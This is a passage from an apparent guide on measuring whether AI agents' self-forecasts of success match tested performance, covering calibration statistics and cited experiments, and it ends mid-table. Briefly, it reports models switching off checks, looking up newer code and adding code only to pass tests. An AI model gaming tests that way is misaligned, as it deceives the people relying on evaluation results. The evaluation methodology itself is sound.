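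These studies probably disagree because the agents differed in how much they could check after finishing. A research agent can compare the man it found with each clue in the question, and a household agent can see whether the bread is still on the floor. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code, because running the tests would have given away the answer. If this explanation is right, a coding agent that can run some tests of its own should judge its finished work better than theirs did, but none of the three studies tested that.

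When to ask often depends on the decision. Someone choosing between agents has to ask before the work, unless they pay every agent to do it, while someone deciding whether to accept a patch has to ask afterwards. A user can also ask at both times and keep the lower estimate. In Kaddour and colleagues' data, this reduced overconfidence from 39 points with ordinary reviews to 29 for GPT, and from 34 to 26 for Claude. Gemini's overconfidence stayed almost the same, and the estimates did not become noticeably better at identifying failures.

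### Choosing the wording

The bug-finding instruction was to look for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail, and then give the probability that it would succeed. The share of failed patches that the reviewer rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

One task required the search function of OpenLibrary, an online library catalog, to return an extra identifier for each book. The patch added a single line, and it failed. An ordinary reviewer had found it consistent with the surrounding code and given it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs followed the identifier further, saw that a later step would leave it out of the reply, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

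A change of wording can lower overconfidence in two ways. It may help the reviewer notice real faults, in which case forecasts fall further for patches that fail than for patches that pass. Or it may lower forecasts regardless of whether the patch is good. Only the first helps the user pick out bad work. For GPT, the effect was almost entirely the second. Its forecasts fell by 11 points on patches that passed and by 12 on patches that failed, and its ability to tell them apart did not improve.

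Simple recalibration works better than the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's ordinary forecasts to fit its results, which left an average gap of 1 point between forecasts and success rates, compared with 30 points for the bug-finding prompt. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT's reviews separated good patches from bad ones so poorly that a well-calibrated forecast would be close to 35% for nearly every task.

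Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. The bug-finding prompt may have helped these two models tell failures from successes, though with so few solved tasks either difference could be chance (p = .09 for Claude and .18 for Gemini). A bug-finding review costs more than twice as much, at 52 cents against 23. A user who has a record of the agent's past forecasts and results can correct for overconfidence at no cost, and should pay for the longer review only if it turns up faults. The bug-finding prompt is the better default for a user who has no such record and so can't make that correction.

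It may also help to ask about something other than confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models rate their finished answers from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, across 38 kinds of task. They treated a high rating for effort as a sign of likely failure. Effort was most often the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on recall tasks. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones by about 7 to 10 percentage points. A user would gain less, because the best of the seven ratings is known only after the answers have been checked. For a job like the slow query, which takes reasoning, effort is the safer choice.

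The same group tried asking before the task. On a set of hard questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer all of them. When it was allowed to decline, it got 32% of the questions it attempted right, and 39% when the prompt also told it to first consider the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash rarely declined, so its accuracy rose only from 52% to 53%.

Telling the agent to answer as a senior database engineer is unlikely to help. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models detailed personas, the models described themselves more consistently from one conversation to the next, but their behavior still did not match those descriptions.

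### Asking for a probability

An agent's numerical estimate of its chance of success is easier to test than a yes, and past results show how much to lower it. "I'm fairly confident" can't be tested or adjusted in the same way, because different agents may use the phrase for different probabilities.

However, models tend to give the same few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on two thirds of the questions and was right on 79% of those. A 100 from such a model is more a habit than a claim of certainty, and a user who sees it on every job can't use it to tell which jobs are riskier.

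Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked modestly better than 0 to 100 for every model they tried, while a scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Cutting off the bottom of the scale didn't help either. With a range of 60 to 100, the models' answers still clustered near the top. The database question uses steps of 5 because that leaves 21 possible answers, the same number as a scale from 0 to 20. This is only a reasonable guess, since Dai and Wang didn't test percentages in steps of 5 and their questions were much shorter than an agent's job.

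Even on a well-chosen scale, the number an agent gives may not be its probability of success. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Among the four models that did not reason at length before answering, a right answer had higher numerical confidence than a wrong one only 51% to 68% of the time.

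By this evidence, 90% may mean something like "I would submit this". That is still useful if agents tend to submit good work, but the number is best read as a score on the agent's own scale until past results show what success rate goes with it. Kumaran studied confidence in answers already given, and forecasts made before the work starts may be different.

### Repeating the question in fresh sessions

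Everything earlier in a session can affect an agent's next answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an answer just because they could see that they had given it. An agent that has already told the user it can fix a query is therefore a poor judge of whether it can.

The effect also appears in code review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches and rate their correctness. When models rated patches in a new session, they scored a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when they rated a patch in the conversation that had produced it, and to 89% when the rating was part of the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for broken patches, which users most need to catch. Telling a model in a new session that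 the work was its own did not produce the bias.

The 99% figure is not a reason to expect similar results on harder tasks. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also worked in fresh sessions, but reached only 51% to 58% on such tasks. If any part of Khullar and colleagues' result applies to other tasks, it is the difference between the two kinds of session.

That difference is in some doubt. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, argued that models overlook errors in their own output that they would catch in someone else's, and that moving the review to a new session should help. A test with 30 documents containing 150 known errors seemed to confirm this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed those data and found that the significant result came from the first of several runs. With one questionable run removed, fresh sessions scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, on a measure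 that combines the share of real errors found with the share of complaints that were justified. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = .26). But starting a fresh session takes little effort, and none of these studies found it to be worse.

Forecasts made before the work need the same care, because an answer left in the conversation may change what the agent does next. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between narrow self-reports and giving in to the majority was .47 when both were in one conversation, but −.07 when the task was moved to a new one. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but they behaved differently when their answers were no longer in the conversation. The correlation for honesty fell less, from .67 to .53. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

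If the same happens with abilities, users have to build a record of forecasts and results under the conditions in which they will rely on it. Someone who questions ten agents on Monday and gives one of them the job in a new session on Tuesday should also collect the forecasts in one session and the results in a new one. If the agents keep notes between sessions, the user has to clear those notes, or the new session won't be fresh.

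Once the question is fixed, asking it several times takes little effort. Suppose five fresh sessions with one agent produce forecasts of 80%, 85%, 85%, 90% and 40% for the slow query. The average, 76%, is steadier than any single answer, but the 40% is worth investigating. Perhaps in that session the agent noticed that the report reads from a table it has no permission to index. The user can check whether this obstacle is real, and if it is, the other four forecasts failed to account for it.

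Repeating a question and averaging the answers removes only the error that varies between sessions. If a model's forecasts are 35 points too high every time, their average will be too. The 25 models in Contreras's study described themselves in almost the same way across 30 rounds of questions, but on most traits those descriptions had almost no relation to how people saw them behave.

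## How to score self-reports against tested performance

If an agent's forecasts are always 35 points too high, you can find out only by comparing them with its results. This comparison, which psychologists call a validation, requires a batch of tasks, a forecast for each, a fair judgment of each result and simple arithmetic.

### Running the test

The tasks should come from the work the agent will do. A company that wants an agent to repair its login service could list last year's faults, leave out any whose repair it can't check, and draw fifty at random. People who choose tasks by hand tend to favor tidy, well-described ones, and the agent's forecasts may be more accurate for those than for the rest. The user also has to set the instructions, tools, time limit and number of attempts in advance.

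Next, the user asks for a forecast on every task and stores the forecasts before any work begins. The working agent should not see them. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a separate probe collected each probability, so the forecast could not influence when the working agent stopped or which tools it used.

The agent then attempts the tasks, and a person or program without access to the forecasts determines which attempts succeeded. Hidden tests can grade code. A lawyer can grade a contract summary against a written list of required points, without knowing which agent wrote it. The forecasts are withheld because a lawyer who knows that the agent was 95% sure may read an ambiguous sentence more kindly.

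A single attempt is weak evidence of how well an agent does a task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They tested 432 combinations of model, instructions, time limit and other settings on each task, running each combination five times. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between combinations explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation between runs of the same combination.

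Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing setups takes about five runs of each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, put the number at 8 to 16 for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Averages over many tasks vary less between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of each of six agents on a standard set of coding problems. An agent's overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs.

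Money for scoring one agent's forecasts is usually better spent on more tasks than on repeated attempts at the same ones. The forecasts have to be compared across tasks, so a hundred different faults attempted once each are more informative than twenty attempted five times each. Repeats are worth paying for when suitable tasks are scarce.

### What spoils a criterion

The agent may already have seen the test's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company gave up on this popular coding test partly because models had seen its problems and solutions in training. OpenAI also reviewed the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about one in six of all the problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

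Leaked solutions raise the measured success rate, so an overconfident agent can look well calibrated. Tests that reject correct work lower the rate and make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Using private tasks from the user's own records avoids most leaks, as long as the repairs never appeared in public code.

Agents can also cheat during the test. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, has recorded models looking up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix, switching off checks, and adding code only to pass the tests. The user should therefore keep the tests and the correct fix where the agent can't reach them.

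An agent's own check of its work can't replace an outside test. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, agents checked only whether the answer had the right format in about three quarters of runs. Telling the agents not to submit until their own checks convinced them barely changed this.

Many researchers have another model judge the results, which is cheap but risky if the judge makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated stronger ones. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges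 gave higher scores to their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The models tested in both papers are now old.

Judge models can also make worthless self-reports look valid. In Contreras's study, judge models' ratings of a model's behavior agreed with the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same replies did not. Anyone who uses a judge model should therefore have people score some of the same work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which the judge's verdicts matched those of human experts in 90% to 95% of cases. The remaining errors can still be a serious problem if they are mostly on tasks that the agent failed but was highly confident it had completed.

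Finally, the tasks may all be too easy or too hard to show whether forecasts separate successes from failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had this problem with a simulated shopping site where agents succeeded only about 1% of the time. Two or three tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt, which was too few to show whether confidence was higher in the successful attempts.

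The need for enough failures can conflict with the advice to use real work, since an agent that succeeds on 97% of real faults fails on only about three in a hundred. The user can add harder faults to get more failures, but should score them separately, because the results on them don't reflect the agent's success rate on the job.

### Scoring ten forecasts by hand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gives forecasts for ten old faults in the login service and then fixes four of them.

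| Result | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Fixed | .95, .90, .80, .70 |
| Not fixed | .95, .90, .85, .80, .75, .60 |

In the formulas below, p is the forecast for a task, y is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of tasks.

Overconfidence is the simplest measure:

overconfidence = average p − average y

The agent's average forecast is 82% and its success rate is 40%, so it is overconfident by 42 percentage points. Ten tasks are enough to show that the forecasts are too high, because with four successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 12% to 74%, which is entirely below 82%.

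AUROC measures discrimination. Pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs with the success higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (successes × failures)

Pairing each of the four successes with each of the six failures makes 24 pairs. The fixed fault with a forecast of .95 has a higher forecast than five failures and ties with one, which gives 5.5 points. The fixed faults at .90, .80 and .70 give 4.5, 2.5 and 1. The total is 13.5, and 13.5 ÷ 24 = .56, only slightly better than the .50 expected from guessing.

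Ten tasks provide very little information about discrimination. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for this AUROC runs from about .18 to .94. With the same mix of results, it would be about .45 to .68 for 100 tasks and .50 to .62 for 400. A user can learn from a few tasks that an agent is badly overconfident, but needs hundreds to establish that it has a slight ability to tell which tasks it will fail.

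The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier score = sum of (p − y)² ÷ N

The success at .95 adds only .0025 to the sum, while the failure at .95 adds .9025. The ten squared errors add up to 4.14, so the average, which is the score, is .414. Lower is better. Forecasting the actual success rate of 40% every time would have scored .24, but nobody knows that rate in advance. Forecasting 50% every time takes no knowledge of the agent and would have scored .25, so this agent's forecasts, taken at face value, are worse than having none.

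A poor Brier score can come from forecasts that are too high, from forecasts in the wrong order, or from both. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, reviews a way to separate them that began in weather forecasting:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score for always forecasting the actual success rate, here .24. To find the other two, sort the tasks by forecast and merge neighbouring groups whenever the lower forecasts had the higher success rate. Stop when success rates never fall as forecasts rise. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. The ten tasks end up in three groups:

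| Forecasts | Fixed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| .60 | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| .70 to .85 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| .90 to .95 | 2 of 4 | 50% |

Replacing each forecast with its group's success rate lowers the Brier score from .414 to .22. That drop of .194 is the miscalibration. Discrimination is the difference between .24 and .22, which is only .02. Nearly all the avoidable error therefore comes from the level of the forecasts. Even .02 overstates discrimination, because the groups were chosen to fit these ten results.

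Many AI researchers also report expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and average the gap between forecast and success in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (tasks in bin ÷ N) × |success rate in bin − average forecast in bin|

For the ten tasks, ECE is .42 if a forecast on a boundary, such as .80, goes into the bin above and .48 if it goes into the bin below. Forecasts often fall on boundaries because models favour round numbers. As Dai and Wang point out, this preference also leaves most bins with few forecasts or none, which makes ECE unreliable. Small samples make it even less reliable. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), ECE varied much more across random samples of 50 items than across samples of 500 drawn from the same set of 771.

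A low ECE also doesn't show that forecasts are useful. Hathidara notes that an agent that always forecasts its own average success rate has an ECE near zero. When Hathidara trained an agent to state its confidence more accurately, its ECE over all steps fell from .42 to between .05 and .12, depending on the training method. But its average confidence also fell, from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed.

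AUROC also needs a comparison, because a respectable score can still be lower than a simple rule's. Before training, the same agent's step-by-step confidence had an AUROC of .74, while a rule that only ranked earlier steps above later ones reached .82, because failed attempts ran longer. A user can run a similar check by ranking faults by the number of files involved, for example. If that works as well as the forecasts, the forecasts add little.

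An AUROC also depends on which successes and failures are compared. In the first three steps, Hathidara's untrained agent had an AUROC of .83 for telling tasks apart, but only .61 for telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. The first figure is relevant to deciding which faults to hand over, and the second to deciding whether to stop a run and start again.

A single grading error could also distort the scores for these ten tasks. If a judge model with the agent's own blind spots had passed the failed task on which the agent reported .95 confidence, it would still have graded the other nine correctly. But measured overconfidence would have dropped from .42 to .32, and AUROC would have risen from .56 to .72.

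### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration means correcting new forecasts using past results. The simplest way is to subtract the average error. For the agent above, that means taking 42 points off every forecast, so 90% becomes 48%. This lowers the Brier score for the ten tasks from .414 to .238, slightly better than always forecasting 40%.

The AUROC is still .56, because the order of the forecasts hasn't changed. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that a correction that never reverses the order of two forecasts can change the AUROC only by creating ties. They also show that calibration alone can be of little use. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, and forecasts 50% for every task. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which tasks to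 give it.

Subtraction breaks down for low forecasts, since it would turn 30% into −12%. A common alternative, Platt scaling, works on log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p):

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The user fits a and b to past results. The corrected forecasts always stay between 0% and 100%, and they keep their original order if b is positive. Isotonic regression can fit more complicated patterns, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

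The user should fit the chosen method on one part of the record and test it on another. Otherwise it will look better than it is. The test should also include the Brier score, because a correction can improve calibration by throwing away useful distinctions between forecasts. A study of image classifiers had recommended sorting forecasts into bins and replacing each forecast with its bin's success rate. In Resin's reanalysis, this cut the miscalibration component by about 85% on one set of images, but it more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of misclassified images from 4.9% to 11.0%. A smoothed form of isotonic regression improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy.

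A user who averages several forecasts should recalibrate the average rather than the separate forecasts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that an average of well-calibrated forecasts is generally not well calibrated.

Recalibration can put two agents' forecasts on the same scale. If the user with the broken login service had a record for each agent, they could correct the 90% and the 70% and then compare them. But if both agents discriminate as poorly as the one in the example, each corrected forecast will be close to that agent's past success rate, so the choice will depend almost entirely on which agent did better in the test.

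### Comparing several agents

To find out whether agents with higher forecasts do better work, the user needs two numbers per agent, both from the same set of tasks. One is its average forecast, x, and the other is its success rate, y. The correlation between them is

r = sum of (x − average x)(y − average y) ÷ √[sum of (x − average x)² × sum of (y − average y)²]

Across the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, the correlation between average forecasts and tested performance is −.68 for forecasts made before the work and −.11 for those made after it. Three models are too few for either figure to mean much.

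When only a few agents are tested, the correlation r between their self-reports and their performance has a wide confidence interval. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of agents, and convert both ends back to r. Suppose ten agents give r = .29, the average that Zell and Krizan found for people. Then z is .30, the margin is .74, and the interval for r runs from about −.42 to .78. This result is consistent with self-reports being an excellent guide to ability, but also with weaker agents tending to rate themselves higher. With three agents, n − 3 is zero, so the method gives no interval.

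With 47 agents, the confidence interval for an observed correlation of .29 would just exclude zero. A researcher needs about 91 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. Giving each agent more tasks makes its success rate more precise but does not make up for having few agents. Agents built on the same model are likely to resemble each other, so ten agents that share three models may provide little more evidence than three agents. Few buyers can test enough agents to learn whether self-reports predict which one is best, but they can still learn which of their own candidates performed best.

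### Correcting the correlation

The correlation between self-reports and test scores can be smaller than it should be if the scores are noisy or the tested agents are too similar. Personnel psychologists have a formula to correct for each problem.

The first uses the reliability of the criterion, which is the correlation to expect between two independent measurements of the same performance:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √reliability

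Suppose agents' forecasts correlate .20 with their scores on a single run, and a single run has a reliability of .46, the figure from Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments. Corrected for the unreliability of the scores, the correlation is .20 ÷ √.46, or .29. The reliability figure comes from different setups of a few models, so users would need to estimate reliability from repeated runs in their own setting.

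Reducing the noise by averaging several runs is better than correcting for it. The average of k runs has a reliability of k × reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × reliability], where the reliability on the right is for one run. Averaging five runs would raise a reliability of .46 to .81. In a human example from Sackett and colleagues, supermarket cashiers' scanning speed had a reliability of .80 over one week and .95 over four.

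Because the formula divides by the reliability, a low reliability estimate produces a large correction. Sackett and colleagues therefore advise choosing the higher of two credible estimates to be cautious. The corrected figure estimates how well self-reports predict an agent's long-run performance. A user who is handing over only one job should use the uncorrected .20, because the result of a single run includes noise.

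The second problem is restricted range, which arises here when a user tests only the agents that gave high forecasts. When the user chose the agents by their forecasts alone, the correction is

corrected r = u × r ÷ √[1 + r² × (u² − 1)]

where u is the standard deviation of forecasts among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those tested. Suppose it is 20 points among fifty candidates and 10 among the ten on the shortlist, so u is 2. An observed correlation of .20 becomes .38.

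That correction is accurate only if u is. If the user had drawn up the shortlist by price, the ten agents' forecasts might vary about as much as everyone else's, so u would be close to 1 and the correlation of .20 would need no correction. Someone who borrowed a u of 2 from another study would still report .38. Any u above 1 raises the correlation, so borrowing a value from a more selective setting always overstates validity. Personnel researchers overstated the validity of work samples and ability tests this way for decades.

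The two corrections also compound. Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for reliability first, which raises .20 to .29, and then for range, which raises it to .52 when u is 2. Most of the .52 comes from the corrections, which also increase the uncertainty. With ten agents, the 95% interval around the original .20 reaches up to .74, and the reliability correction alone would raise that limit to 1.09, which is impossible for a correlation.

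When there is no credible value for u, Sackett and colleagues recommend making no range correction and stating that the result is probably an underestimate. Users of AI agents can often calculate u from their own data, because forecasts take little effort to collect. They can ask all fifty candidates for forecasts and test only ten.

### Signs of a bad validation, and when to repeat it

An AUROC above .9 on difficult work is suspicious. The agent may have solved the tasks before giving its forecasts, or the grader may have seen the forecasts. If neither happened, the tasks may be a mix of trivial and impossible ones that any forecaster could tell apart.

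Missing results are easy to overlook. Wiedmann and colleagues' agents finished only 62% of their runs on a task about RNA structure. If 62 of 100 runs finish and 50 of those succeed, the success rate is 81% when the user drops the unfinished runs and 50% when the user counts them as failures. They should usually count as failures, because an agent that runs out of time leaves its user without a finished result.

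Forecasts can be missing too. Hathidara's scoring replaced any unreadable confidence with 50%. One untrained model gave a readable figure in only 8% of cases, so its AUROC of .50 mostly reflected the replacement value. *Agentic Self-Awareness* compares setups' Brier scores and ECEs on one set of computer tasks, using only the 46 tasks with valid probabilities from every setup to keep the comparison fair.

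Another useful check is to leave out one task at a time and recalculate, because no decision should rest on a result that depends on one failure. In the ten-task example, dropping the failure at .60 lowers AUROC from .56 to .48, which is worse than guessing.

Even a sound validation goes out of date and needs repeating, most obviously when the model version changes. Barkan and colleagues found less overconfidence in the more capable Claude models, but no such trend among the GPT or Llama models. A correction fitted to an old version could therefore be too strong or too weak for the new one. The user should record the model version, where the provider discloses it, with every forecast.

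Changes to the instructions, time limit or tools can matter just as much. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments, the amount of information agents had about the task affected their scores more than the choice of model did. Agents with more information also predicted their own scores more accurately. More time raised the largest model's scores but lowered the two smaller models' scores. A tool that let agents check their answers against the solution sharply reduced their prediction errors, so adding or removing even a weaker checking tool could make an existing correction to their self-reports wrong.

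A new kind of task needs a new test, because an agent that can predict which login faults it will fix may be unable to predict which contracts it will misread. Between full validations, the user can keep recording forecasts and results from ordinary work. Twenty new tasks are enough to reveal a large change in the success rate. If the old rate was 40%, a new rate below about 20% or above about 60% is unlikely to be chance. Detecting a smaller change, or a decline in the agent's ability to predict which tasks it will complete, takes far more tasks.

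## How well current AI agents predict their own success

Most language models tested so far predict a higher success rate than they achieve. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, for example, one model solved 22% of its tasks but predicted a 77% success rate when it reviewed its own patches. Models usually predict which tasks they will fail better than chance, but often only slightly.

Researchers have studied how well models predict their own success since at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) lists it among several papers that found models can tell problems they will solve from problems they may fail. Other studies have reached different conclusions, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways. Much of this work concerns answers that a model has already given.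 In three experiments, Barkan and colleagues instead asked models for forecasts before or during the work.

### Forecasts for short coding tasks

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection. It tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Each model read a problem and, under instructions not to solve it, estimated how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake".

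Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Most had an AUROC above .50, so they tended to predict a higher chance of success on problems they could solve.

Barkan and colleagues then ranked the models in each family by general ability, measured by their average scores on four standard tests. Only the Claude family got better at predicting its own success as ability rose. Its overconfidence fell at every step, and its AUROC tended to rise.

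The fall in overconfidence could reflect higher success rates rather than better forecasts. If one model forecasts 90% success and solves 40% of problems, and its successor makes the same forecast but solves 60%, overconfidence drops from 50 percentage points to 30. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that Claude's forecasts improved, because a higher success rate doesn't by itself make a model better at ranking problems by how likely it is to solve them. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the most capable model was not necessarily the best at predicting its own success.

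### Contracts that cost money to fail

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor offered nine contracts in sequence, each for a BigCodeBench problem. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. After each contract it accepted, the model received the result, and the whole history stayed in the conversation. It was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

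Half the contracts were for problems the model could solve and half for problems it couldn't. There are 512 possible orders of nine such contracts, and Barkan and colleagues ran each model through all of them. A model that accepted everything would make nothing on average, and so would one that declined everything. Perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract offered. In general,

profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

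Over the nine contracts, GPT-4.1's forecasts stayed high, its acceptance rate barely fell, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not improve. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but their AUROC improved only slightly. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones.

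A model can earn more without judging contracts any better if it accepts only the ones it forecasts it is most likely to solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gains a dollar for each solvable contract it accepts and loses a dollar for each unsolvable one. If it accepts 95 of 100 contracts, 48 solvable and 47 not, it makes one dollar. If it keeps the same forecasts but accepts only the 50 contracts with the highest, it might take 32 solvable contracts and 18 unsolvable ones, and make 14 dollars. The forecasts are equally informative in both cases, but a model that accepts nearly every contract barely uses them. A model that couldn't tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones would make about nothing on average, however few it accepted.

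The design also limited what models could learn from experience. Because every order of contracts appeared once, success on one contract did not help predict whether the next was solvable. Models could mainly learn that half of the contracts were unsolvable. None fully learned this, since every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%.

Acceptance rates fell more than forecasts did, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to caution about losses. A model that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a forecast above 50%. They looked for the cutoff that best explained each model's choices at each level of profit, and found that the models kept to their cutoffs quite consistently. At the cutoff, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

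p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the profit so far, p is the cutoff, and u is the value that the model's choices imply for each level of profit. If a model with no profit yet accepts only when its estimated chance of success is above 75%, its choices imply that losing a dollar is three times as bad as gaining one is good. All the models weighed losses more heavily than gains, which partly offset their overconfidence.

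The match between forecasts and decisions is weaker evidence than it looks for Barkan and colleagues' view that models report their confidence reliably, because each model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "30%" may decline simply to stay consistent. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, most of the link between what models said and what they did disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation.

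The choice of contracts is another limitation. To get an even split for all their initial models, Barkan and colleagues used 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, leaving out the 676 that only some models could solve. (They swapped a few problems to keep the split even for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) A model could therefore do well by identifying problems that are hard for any model, without any information about its own strengths. The contracts included hardly any jobs that one agent could do and another could not, which are the jobs that matter most to someone choosing between two agents.

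### Forecasts during longer work

Agents usually work in many steps and could revise their forecasts as they learn more about the task. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix a reported fault in an existing program. The agent could run up to 70 commands or scripts per task, which was nearly always enough. It estimated its chance of success after each one and again after submitting its fix. The researchers told the agent that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

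These tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning before the first forecast, so some models could reason normally, unlike in the first two experiments. The experiment covered ten setups, five with OpenAI models and five with Anthropic models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two.

For most models, forecasts did not improve as the work went on, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. In four setups (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), estimates made after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than those made after the first step. The models that reasoned did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

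The Sonnet models' forecasts were most informative early in the work. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. For example, a model might start with 70% confidence on every task. After ten steps, it might be at 90% on the tasks it will solve and 75% on the rest, which makes the two groups easy to tell apart. After forty steps, it might be at 95% and 93%, which makes them much harder to tell apart. In the experiment, AUROC rose and then fell below its starting value. A user who asked one of these models how the work was going would therefore have got a better answer near the beginning than near the end.

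Several Sonnet models regained accuracy when they estimated their chances again after submitting a fix and being told it was about to be tested. Mabe and West's review of human self-assessment found that people judge themselves more accurately when they expect someone to check, and being told about the test may have had a similar effect on the models. Looking back over the finished work could equally explain the improvement. Barkan and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

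Some of the overconfidence in this experiment may come from the faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But faulty tests can't explain why the Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, because the final result of each task was the same at every step.

### Models compared with people

None of these experiments included people, so they can't show whether models are worse than people at judging themselves. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks. In three of its five studies, both groups did a short practice round with feedback, then estimated their total score before the task and again after it.

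In one study by Cash and colleagues, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches showed. In another, 110 people and four chatbots answered 22 questions about facts that are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last had 30 questions about an unnamed university, based on data that isn't online. Every quiz question had two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 11 of the 22 right and 15 of the 30. Each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and each quiz 100 times.

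| Task | Who | Correct | Expected before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | .79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | .76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | .74 |
| 22 obscure facts | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | .50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | .57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | .62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | .65 |
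| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | .48 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | .52 |
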